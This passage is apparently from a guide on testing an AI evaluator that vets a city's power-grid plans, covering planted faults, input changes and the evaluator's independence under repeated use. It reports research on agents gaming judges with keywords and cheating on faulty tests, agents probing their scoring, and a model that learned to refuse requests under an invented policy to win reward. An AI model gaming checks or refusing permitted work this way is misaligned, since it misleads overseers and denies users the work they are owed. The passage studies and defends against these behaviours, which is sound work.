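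#### When some plans are hard for everyone

Two evaluators may fail together because a plan is difficult, and not because they think alike. The city can allow for this by sorting the plans by difficulty before it calculates the expected number of joint misses. Suppose that half of the 100 violating plans are easy and half are hard:

| Plans | Optimiser misjudges | Evaluator misses | Joint misses if independent within the group |
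|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 50 hard | 18 | 9 | 3.24 |

Difficulty raises the expected number of joint misses from 2 to about 3.3. The other 4.7 of the 8 observed joint misses need another explanation, such as a shared model or shared data.

Difficulty explained even less in Kohli's study. Adjusting the simulation for how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences explained only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5 per cent when disagreement was divided more finely, into ten levels. The true share could be larger, because disagreement among people may not capture what makes a question hard for a model.

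The unadjusted count is the right one for deciding how far to trust the evaluator, because a plan that both components miss does the same harm whatever the reason. The adjusted count helps the city choose a remedy. If most joint misses involve plans that are hard for every available model, adding another model will not help much, and the city should collect better evidence or have people evaluate those plans.

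### Alarms that need no answer key

Trusted answers are expensive and only available for past plans. For new plans, the city can look for contradictions between answers, which prove that at least one answer is wrong but don't show what the right answer is.

The simplest way to detect a faulty evaluator is to count how often two evaluators disagree. If each is right about at least 90 of 100 plans, they can disagree on no more than 20. If they disagree on 30, at least one of them falls short of that standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this method by checking whether there is at least one possible answer key under which all the judges meet a stated standard. If there is none, the alarm goes off. The alarm cannot identify the faulty judge, and it never goes off when all the judges make the same mistake, which is the case that worries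 the city most.

Gorbett and colleagues' *consistency floor* can detect some of those shared mistakes. It turns each claim into a pair of opposites, exactly one of which is true. For the grid, these might be "this cooling centre will have power for at least three hours" and "this cooling centre will have power for less than three hours". The city asks each component about the two claims separately. If both components accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake, and the city can tell this without knowing how long the power will last.

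The number of such cases is a lower bound on the number of shared errors. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the shared error. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Because that model's answers are consistent, they look just like correct ones. In the experiments, once the researchers had removed the models' general tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in the models' text, depending on the dataset.

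This alarm is less useful for a component trained to answer opposite questions consistently. Such a component will rarely contradict itself, so the floor falls towards zero even if its answers are often wrong. The alarm also works only if the paired questions are true opposites. If a plan helps some households in the eastern district and harms others, an evaluator might sensibly deny both that the plan is fair to the district and that it is unfair. The city should therefore use paired questions for facts and definite thresholds, such as hours of power or the share of load served, and take disputes about fairness to the people concerned.

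## Testing the evaluator with planted faults and altered inputs

Measuring error correlation requires dozens of cases in which the optimiser made a mistake and a trusted answer is available. A city that has built only a few plans will not have that many, but it can make its own test cases. A tester changes one thing in an ordinary plan, where the effect on the correct verdict is known, and compares the evaluator's verdicts before and after the change.

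### Planted faults

A *planted fault* is an option with a known violation, inserted to see whether the evaluator catches it. In the grid example, an engineer could move a battery in plan C so that one district's backup power drops to 22 per cent of its load, below the council's minimum of 30 per cent. The evaluator receives the altered plan in the usual format, among real plans and without warning. The audit office keeps a list of the planted plans and withdraws them before the council votes.

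Some planted faults should be obvious, so that an evaluator that misses them can be rejected without further testing. Others should score well on the optimiser's objective. For example, a plan might cost only $9.6 million and serve 45 per cent of the under-served load overall, but leave one district with nothing.

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) describes a prototype that uses Claude Sonnet 4 to check social-science proposals for ethical problems before a committee sees them. To test it, Grohmann had a different model, GPT-4o, write 25 fictional proposals, each with a specified ethical issue. In one, a hospital consultant plans to interview patients on the ward he runs. The consent procedure looks sound, but patients who depend on him for treatment may not feel free to refuse. The prototype found 24 of the 25 issues, including this one. It missed the issue in a scheme to reward homeless people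 for joining the labour market. Grohmann saw the scheme as an attempt to impose social norms, but accepts that many human reviewers would have thought it harmless. Testers should plant violations that people agree on, since otherwise a miss may only be a difference of opinion.

#### What a clean result proves

If an evaluator misses a share p of faults like the planted ones, its chance of catching all n planted faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest miss rate compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence.

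| Faults planted | Faults missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 18% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

An evaluator that catches all 60 planted faults may therefore miss as many as one violation in 20, and the city needs about 300 faults to lower that limit to one in 100. Grohmann's result is encouraging but compatible with a miss rate of 18 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the faults are separate cases, since testing 60 versions of the same fault at different sites reveals little more than testing one.

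The difficulty of the faults matters as much as their number. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The models found nearly all of the first set, which was basic, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. A city that plants only false statements could miss this weakness, so it should also submit some plans with a necessary fact missing, such as the hours of backup power in the eastern district.

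Grading the faults by severity shows where an evaluator starts to fail. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 subtle, clear or blatant errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They spread each paper's errors over three copies to keep the number per copy realistic. When asked only to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 detected 60.5 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9 per cent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's figure to 37.3 per cent. A test result therefore applies only to the model and instructions tested, and a city that changes either has to test again.

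The evaluator should also get the same instructions in the test as in normal use. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in scientific papers, cites earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked to look for errors. An evaluator told to look for planted faults may do better in the test than on the council's real shortlist.

#### Counting false alarms

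An evaluator that rejects every plan will catch every planted fault, so the test needs acceptable plans too. Zubeldia and colleagues included a clean copy of each paper and found that most systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent. Neither Litvak nor Grohmann measured false positives.

An evaluator can catch most violations and still wrongly flag most acceptable cases. *PROBE* (2026), which studies whether AI agents that use software tools comply with written policies, compared a language-model judge with two human annotators on 207 cases. The judge caught 38 of the 42 violations the annotators found (90 per cent), but it also flagged 121 of the 165 cases they considered acceptable. On one policy that the researchers classed as critical, every violation the judge reported was a false alarm. Both annotators had co-written the study, so their verdicts were not fully independent of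 it, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Faults that a search finds

A perfect score on planted faults may be weak evidence that the evaluator will catch the faults in plans the optimiser proposes. The optimiser's search favours plans whose faults its model overlooks, and these may not be the faults engineers think to plant.

Suppose the evaluator cannot detect when a plan counts the same battery towards two districts. The engineers plant 60 faults drawn at random from a set of violations. Double counting makes up 1 per cent of that set, so there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the 60 involves it. If the optimiser cannot detect double counting either, plans that contain it will seem to cost less, and the optimiser may propose one every time. The evaluator could then detect all 60 planted faults but miss the fault in every plan the optimiser proposes.

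The limit of 5 per cent therefore applies only to faults chosen in the same way as the planted ones. In the earlier count of joint misses, the evaluator missed 10 per cent of violations overall but 40 per cent of those the optimiser had misjudged. The size of this gap in real ethical decision-support systems is unknown.

The city can use the optimiser to create more realistic test cases in two ways:

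- **Remove a rule.** Testers drop the minimum for under-served districts and ask the optimiser for the cheapest plans that break it. These plans have a known violation and are attractive by construction, but the optimiser has not misjudged them.
- **Introduce an error.** Testers give a copy of the optimiser a forecast that understates demand in a heatwave, and let it search as usual. Engineers with the correct forecast then work out which of its plans would fail.

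The second method takes more work but imitates a real mistake. If the evaluator normally reads the optimiser's forecast, it should receive the false forecast as well, because the aim is to find out whether either component detects the error.

### Changes that should and should not alter a verdict

The tester plants faults to check whether the evaluator detects a bad plan, and alters inputs to find out what its verdicts depend on. The tester decides the correct response before making each change.

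| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Hide the proposal's author, or name a different one | Verdict stays |
| Remove the optimiser's justification | Verdict stays, unless the justification contained a necessary fact |
| Reverse the order of the options | Verdict stays |
| Reword the plan or the criterion without changing its meaning | Verdict stays |
| Change a morally relevant fact | Verdict changes, in a direction agreed beforehand |

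Language models can give different verdicts on identical inputs, so the tester first has to measure this *rerun noise* by repeating the unaltered case. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Weng, Feng and Xie reworded the policy that models used to judge the safety of AI agents' actions. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9 per cent of its verdicts after each rewording, but it also changed 6.8 per cent when the input stayed the same. Without the reruns, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges.

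#### Author and justification

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) collected 192,000 ratings from four models, which scored their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, one with no author named and nine with a stated author, such as "a person from China" or a particular language model.

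With no author named, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of judge and writer. Naming a person from China as the author lowered it for all four models. DeepSeek's model had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. It scored one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". These models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on a new one. The city could present the same plan as the work of its planning software, a residents' group and a battery company. If one of the labels names the evaluator's own model, the test also checks for self-preference. Three of the four models agreed less with statements they were told they had written, so the tester should look for shifts in both directions.

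*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, used 2,939 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Adding a sentence such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made four models 1.9 percentage points more likely to blame the writer. Adding that other people thought the writer had overreacted raised blame by 4.3 points. Other people's opinions might be evidence in a personal quarrel, but adding "this option has wide support" to a plan for the grid should not affect a verdict on whether a cooling centre keeps its power.

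#### Order and wording

An evaluator can become more stable without becoming a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of two options changed 14.3 per cent of a model's verdicts on ambiguous moral dilemmas. After the researchers trained the model on moral argument, using its own judgements as the reward, the figure fell to 6.6 per cent. However, the trained model accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2 per cent. When it was given the same dispute from each side, it agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often as before.

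Models' verdicts are generally stable under small changes of wording. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, minor edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the models were simply rerun. Newer models have also been stable in small tests. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models across 262 questions about moral priorities and their paraphrases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models each kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded dilemmas. Changing only a person's demographic details still altered some verdicts. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on two of ten such cases when it answered immediately and on one when it reasoned first.

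Larger changes in presentation have more effect, even when the events stay the same. Telling the forum stories from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8 per cent, although the stories were unaltered. The city should therefore choose one format for plans and questions before the evaluation and use it for every plan.

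The wording of the criteria needs the same test. Weng and colleagues reworded policies and had three annotators confirm that each kept its meaning. The rewordings changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, beyond the changes expected from rerunning the same wording. Moving an exception to the start of the policy usually had the largest effect. GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier model they tested, showed no changes beyond that rerun baseline on average.

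#### Changing a fact that matters

An evaluator that approves everything will pass every test in which the verdict should stay the same. The city therefore also needs tests in which the verdict should change. For example, if the criterion requires three hours of backup power at a cooling centre, one version of a plan might provide four hours and another two.

Weng and colleagues made the equivalent change to the rules by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one. The judges changed 32 to 71 per cent of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe, as they should. This real change had at least three times the effect of the worst cosmetic one, which seems to contradict Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength. Even so, a 9 per cent error from moving a clause is too large to ignore when a council is choosing one plan.

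The correct response is less clear when a fact changes the moral balance without crossing a threshold. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the people affected relatives instead of strangers. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest average effect on the models but the smallest on the 132 people surveyed (8.3 points), who responded most to relationships (12.2 points). Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did when the facts changed.

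For the city, this means an evaluator that matches residents' verdicts on a set of plans may not respond as they would when the details change. Residents also have to say which details should matter. They might want a verdict to depend on how many people use ventilators, but not on how movingly someone describes those people.

People need to check the altered cases as well. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 16 records of AI agents' work so that each would break a rule. Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 then missed 5 violations, while three other judges missed 2 each. With so few cases, that difference could easily be chance.

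### Replacing the evaluator

In a replacement test, a second evaluator of different origin judges the same plans, and people examine the disagreements. Changing the model can make a large difference. Pairs of the four main judges in Weng and colleagues' study agreed on 63 to 88 per cent of cases.

When two evaluators disagree, somebody has to find the cause, because the disagreement alone does not show which one is right. Outage records or a site visit may settle a dispute about facts, but the council has to settle disputes about the wording of a criterion or the relative weight of two values. Somebody also has to check a sample of the cases on which the evaluators agree.

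A human panel is a more demanding replacement. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another model marked the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examining committee's. The committee found serious legal errors in the models' written judgments and worried that their fluency could mislead inexperienced lawyers. Well-written plans could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

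Some complete systems have not had this test. In *COMPASS*, Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that scores proposed actions on ethics, legal compliance, carbon emissions and digital sovereignty. They evaluated it with an automatic measure of how similar texts are in meaning and left human validation for later work. A fluent but mistaken assessment could score well on such a measure.

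Human reviewers make mistakes too. *FLAWS* cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended papers for acceptance. The city should plant faults in some of the plans the panel reviews before it treats the panel's verdicts as correct.

### A sample test report

The results in this report on the grid are invented. The tests check the evaluator for three problems that need different remedies. *Incompetence* means the evaluator misses violations wherever they come from. *Bias* means its verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the author. *Dependence* means it misses violations more often when the optimiser has misjudged them. The current evaluator uses the optimiser's demand forecast, while the replacement runs on another developer's model and uses outage records.

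| Test | Current evaluator | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious planted faults missed, out of 60 | 0 | 1 |
| Attractive planted faults missed, out of 60 | 6 | 7 |
| Acceptable plans rejected, out of 60 | 5 | 6 |
| Optimiser's own mistakes missed, out of 40 | 16 | 5 |
| Verdicts changed on rerun, out of 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Verdicts changed when the author was swapped, out of 100 | 14 | 4 |
| Verdicts changed when the justification was removed, out of 100 | 5 | 4 |
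| Verdicts changed when the order was reversed, out of 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Verdicts changed when the plan was reworded, out of 100 | 6 | 5 |
| Verdicts changed when backup power fell below the minimum, out of 40 (all should change) | 38 | 37 |

The current evaluator is reasonably competent. It caught every obvious fault and responded to 38 of the 40 changes that mattered. It missed 10 per cent of the 60 attractive faults, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 5 to 20 per cent. The council has to decide whether that is good enough.

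Changing the order, wording or justification had little effect beyond the normal variation between reruns, but changing the author's name did affect the verdicts. In 12 of the 14 verdicts that changed, the evaluator passed a plan when it was labelled as the planning software's and rejected the same plan when it was labelled as a residents' group's. If the label made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. The city should remove authors' names and run the test again.

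**Dependence.** The current evaluator missed 40 per cent of the optimiser's own mistakes, four times the rate at which it missed attractive planted faults. The replacement evaluator missed about 12 per cent of both groups, which suggests that the difference is not due to the optimiser's mistakes being harder to judge. The replacement also caught 13 of the 16 mistakes that the current evaluator missed. The current evaluator therefore probably shares a source of error with the optimiser.

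The replacement uses a different model and different data, so this comparison cannot show which one accounts for the difference in results. To find out, the city gives the current evaluator the outage records and has it judge the 40 plans again. If it now misses only 7, the shared forecast caused most of the problem, and buying a different model would bring little further improvement. If it still misses 15, the city should try another model.

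## Keeping the evaluator independent over repeated use

A test report describes how the evaluator performed on the plans that existed when the city tested it. After the test, the evaluator's verdicts start to influence what the optimiser proposes. The evaluator can lose its independence without any change to its program, because the optimiser moves towards plans that the evaluator wrongly passes.

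This can happen in three ways:

- The optimiser's team resubmits a plan until the evaluator passes it.
- The team uses the verdicts to train or instruct the optimiser.
- The team adjusts the evaluator until it stops objecting.

Nobody appears to have studied a complete ethical decision-support system over repeated use. The evidence comes from studies of language models, mostly on tasks with right answers, such as mathematics and programming.

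### Resubmitting until something passes

Suppose the evaluator passes a bad plan 5 per cent of the time, and its errors on different versions of the plan are independent. If the team revises the plan after each rejection without removing its fault, the chance that at least one of n versions passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance that a bad plan passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
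| 20 | 64% |
| 45 | 90% |

The team need not intend to deceive anyone. Software that revises a plan until it gets approval could make 20 attempts in an afternoon.

Approval also becomes weaker evidence that a plan is good when plans can be resubmitted. Suppose 80 per cent of plans are good, and on each attempt the evaluator passes a good plan 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent of the time. Nearly 99 per cent of approved plans are good if every plan gets one attempt, but only 86 per cent are if every plan gets up to 20. The evaluator's report should therefore give the number of attempts.

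Assuming a fresh chance of error on each version is a simplification, because an evaluator that reliably detects the fault will reject all 20 versions and one that never detects it will pass the first. But a language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same plan, so the system should return the stored verdict whenever someone resubmits a plan unchanged.

Solving this problem with a more accurate evaluator would take a lot of testing. To keep the overall chance of passing a bad plan at 5 per cent across 20 attempts, the evaluator could pass one only about once in 390 attempts. To establish a rate that low, the city would have to plant nearly 1,200 faults, and the evaluator would have to catch them all.

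### Training the optimiser on the verdicts

Resubmission depends on luck, but training against the evaluator teaches the optimiser which features it rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained small *reward models*, which score answers, to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judges. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, either by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score or by reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose at first and then fell.

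Let d measure how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gain in true score closely followed these curves:

- for the best of n answers, d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n;
- for reinforcement learning, d × (α − β ln d).

Here α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β the damage that builds up later. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of 100 answers gains 1.18 points. The gain peaks at 1.25 points with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 by 60,000. Most of the benefit comes early, so stopping too soon gives up little of it.

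Those experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models to solve school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the smaller model's results on 200 problems not used in training, before and after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
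|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

More accurate judges were generally fooled less, but even the best one accepted more solutions although the model's accuracy did not improve. One solution it accepted was fluent and correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Rewarding correct answers directly did not detectably improve this small model either, so the judges may not explain the lack of a gain, though they probably explain the falls in accuracy. For the larger of Wang's two models, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 5 points, while no judge produced a detectable gain.

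#### How much searching an evaluator can support

An evaluator fitted to people's comparisons, like the preference model in SEED-SET, can support only a limited amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence, d² in Gao and colleagues' notation. Optimising beyond K = ln M adds no benefit and risks worse results. Increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million only doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41 per cent. A city with a few hundred comparisons from residents should therefore optimise only lightly against an evaluator fitted to them.

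*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. In one study, reversing the rewards on a random 40 per cent of questions lowered a model's final score only from 76 to 72 per cent. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the trigger "python". The model learned to use the trigger, and its accuracy fell from 86 per cent to below 1 per cent.

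Suppose the city's evaluator passes every bad plan that promises a "community resilience hub", and 3 per cent of other bad plans. If 2 per cent of bad plans contain the promise, the evaluator passes about 5 per cent of all bad plans. Once the optimiser has learned to put the promise in half of its bad plans, the evaluator passes about 52 per cent of them. The evaluator has not changed, so rerunning the original test would still give 5 per cent.

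The optimiser can learn such tricks without any change to its model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote another model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser had the model open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. Asking the judge to commit to its own answer first is not a reliable defence. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that doing so made results worse in both runs on a task the judge could not solve.

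### Accepted cheats as examples

Verdicts can also spread bad practice through a shared record of past work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to write code merely to satisfy a test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

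Rejecting the cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. This was well below the rate for accepted cheats but far above the rate for agents working alone. Agents who see a rejected cheat can still learn a method that passes the test. In another experiment, a note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

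Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

The results come from programming tasks, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A city whose planning agents share an archive should therefore test the model it uses, for example by adding to the archive an approved plan that counts one battery towards two districts.

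Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The city could also keep rejected plans out of the archive that the optimiser reads, although nobody has tested whether this stops the copying. The evaluator would still need the full record, stored separately, to detect when the same district keeps losing. Starting each planning round with a new agent takes little effort and may prevent some of the carry-over.

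### Adjusting the evaluator until it stops objecting

Every evaluator makes mistakes that somebody should correct. The danger is that people notice wrongful rejections sooner than wrongful approvals, because a team will complain when its plan is rejected, but nobody complains about a wrongly approved plan until it causes a problem such as a power failure.

Suppose the evaluator judges 100 plans, of which 30 contain violations. It correctly rejects 20 of these, misses the other 10, and wrongly rejects 10 good plans. The staff review only the rejected plans and relax the criteria so that the 10 good ones pass. The relaxed criteria also let through 6 of the 20 bad plans that the evaluator had caught.

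| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the 30 reviewed plans | 67% | 80% |
| Correct verdicts on all 100 plans | 80% | 84% |
| Violations missed, out of 30 | 10 | 16 |

Accuracy improves on both measures, but the evaluator now misses more than half of the violations. To prevent this, staff should review a random sample of approvals alongside the rejections, and report missed violations separately from wrongly rejected plans.

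Adjusting the evaluator can also fit it too closely to the cases used to adjust it. Wahi's team tuned a judge's instructions on a subset of 15 cases until it matched human labels 80 per cent of the time. With the same instructions, the judge matched only 51.9 per cent of the labels on the full set of 54. If the full set included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 per cent.

When staff log a change and rerun the old plans, they should compare the new version with both the previous one and the one the council first approved, because ten small relaxations can add up to a large one.

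### Limiting attempts and feedback

No single remedy covers all three problems, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Fewer chances of a lucky pass | A good plan may run out of attempts |
| Coarse feedback | Less for the optimiser to exploit | Honest teams get less help |
| Held-out evaluator | Reveals when rising scores no longer mean better plans | A second evaluator that cannot guide the search |
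| Fresh cases | Tests the evaluator on what the optimiser produces now | New measurements or human judgements |
| Rotation | Less time to adapt to any one evaluator | Scores from different periods are hard to compare |
| Logged changes | Makes gradual relaxation visible | Staff time and slower corrections |

Under the earlier assumptions, a limit of three attempts would rarely block a good plan. A plan that passes 90 per cent of the time would fail all three attempts only once in a thousand. If the evaluator keeps rejecting a good plan for the same mistaken reason, more attempts would not help, and the team should be able to appeal to a person.

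Rotating evaluators can make it easier for a bad plan to pass on resubmission, because each new evaluator may miss its faults. A revised plan should therefore have to satisfy both the evaluator that rejected it and a new one. If each passes a bad plan 5 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will pass it 0.25 per cent of the time, so it has about a 5 per cent chance of passing in 20 attempts. Requiring both approvals also rejects more good plans. If each evaluator passes a good plan 90 per cent of the time, both will pass it 81 per cent of the time.

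Limits on feedback work only if the optimiser cannot get the information elsewhere. AI agents tested in 2026 tried to find out how they were scored, so the scoring code, test cases and stored verdicts need to be kept where the optimiser cannot access them. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi's agents passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test when they could exploit the set-up, but 68 per cent in a clean run.

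Error messages can also reveal expected answers, as the failure reports did to the agents in the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026). For the second study, the researchers removed those answers from the reports and themselves scored the final programs on recordings the agents had not been allowed to optimise against.

### The reusable holdout

A *holdout* is a set of test cases that a designer keeps back to check a finished product. Suppose the evaluator has summer weather and demand records that the optimiser has never used, and scores a plan by the share of the recorded days on which every cooling centre would keep its power. The first score is a fair estimate. But if the team repeatedly revises the plan after seeing its score, the plan will gradually come to suit those particular days.

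Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how reusing a holdout can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome, so no method could predict it correctly more than half the time. When they used the holdout to select 500 of the variables, they measured 63 per cent accuracy on that same holdout.

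Their remedy, *Thresholdout*, stands between the team and the holdout. Applied to the grid, it would work like this:

1. The team submits a plan. The program calculates its score on the optimiser's own days and on the holdout days.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the optimiser's score. The team learns only that the scores agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold also contains noise, so the team cannot work out exactly where it lies.
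4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen margin of the plan's true average score until the budget is spent, even if the team chooses each plan in response to earlier answers. The number of plans can be enormous, provided that few of them fit the optimiser's days much better than days in general. The number of these overfitted plans can grow almost as fast as the square of the holdout's size, but no faster, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out.

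For 50 submissions, a budget of 5 and a margin of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, the proof's constants require about 6 million holdout days, far more than a city has. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. In their own experiment, they avoided overfitting with 10,000 cases and looser settings that the formal guarantee did not cover.

#### One bit at a time

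A simpler method reports only whether a new plan beats the best one so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, set limits in advance on the number of submissions and improvements. This limits the number of different histories of answers that the team could receive. If N is the number of possible histories up to a given improvement, n the number of holdout cases and δ the accepted risk of error at that point, the measured score lies within this margin of the true one:

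√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

For a margin of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, the city would need roughly these numbers of days:

| Use of the holdout | Days needed |
|---|---|
| One plan, scored once | 185 |
| Up to 10 submissions and 2 improvements | 330 |
| Up to 50 submissions and 7 improvements | 1,100 |

Twelve summers contain about 1,100 days. The true requirement is higher, because hot days come in runs and the formula assumes independent cases.

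Bertran and colleagues tested this feedback on AI agents that developed machine-learning models for eight tasks. Agents told only "improved" or "not improved" did as well as agents given full scores, or slightly better. Full scores did not cause visible overfitting either, even over hundreds of attempts, which suggests that reusing a large holdout is often less harmful than the theoretical worst case. Overfitting appeared when the researchers let agents see the test cases and told them to maximise the score above all else. In that setting, the visible score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

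Both methods protect only against fitting the plan to a particular sample of cases. If future summers are hotter than those in the records, the guarantee no longer applies. Neither method protects against a faulty measure. An evaluator that values outages by lost electricity sales will undervalue the eastern district on every day in the holdout, however carefully the city limits the evaluator's answers.

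### Held-out evaluators and fresh cases

A *held-out evaluator* can reveal some of those faults, because it judges the same plans in a different way and the optimiser never receives its verdicts. If the working evaluator's pass rate rises from 60 to 90 per cent over a year while the held-out evaluator's stays at 60, the optimiser has probably learned to satisfy the working evaluator without producing better plans.

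In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show both the value and the limits of checking results with a held-out judge. They trained language models against small judges and used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the held-out judge. The check exposed a problem when the small judges scored without reasoning first, because their scores approached the maximum of 9 while the held-out judge's scores ended up falling.

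When the small judges reasoned before scoring, both sets of scores rose. Reading the answers showed why. A Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it, and add a note that the refusal was correct. The trick even worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's answers to a standard competitor's about 90 per cent of the time.

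The reasoning judges had learned from the held-out judge's reasoning. Small judges trained without access to that reasoning did not lead to answers that fooled it. The city's held-out evaluator should therefore have its own evidence and a different origin from the working one. People should also read a sample of the plans that both evaluators approve. If the team starts using held-out ratings to choose between versions of the optimiser, those ratings have become feedback, and the city needs a new held-out evaluator.

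Fresh cases are necessary because the optimiser's mistakes change. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68 per cent of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. Each year, the city could have engineers judge a sample of the optimiser's latest plans, and add newly planted faults as a further check.

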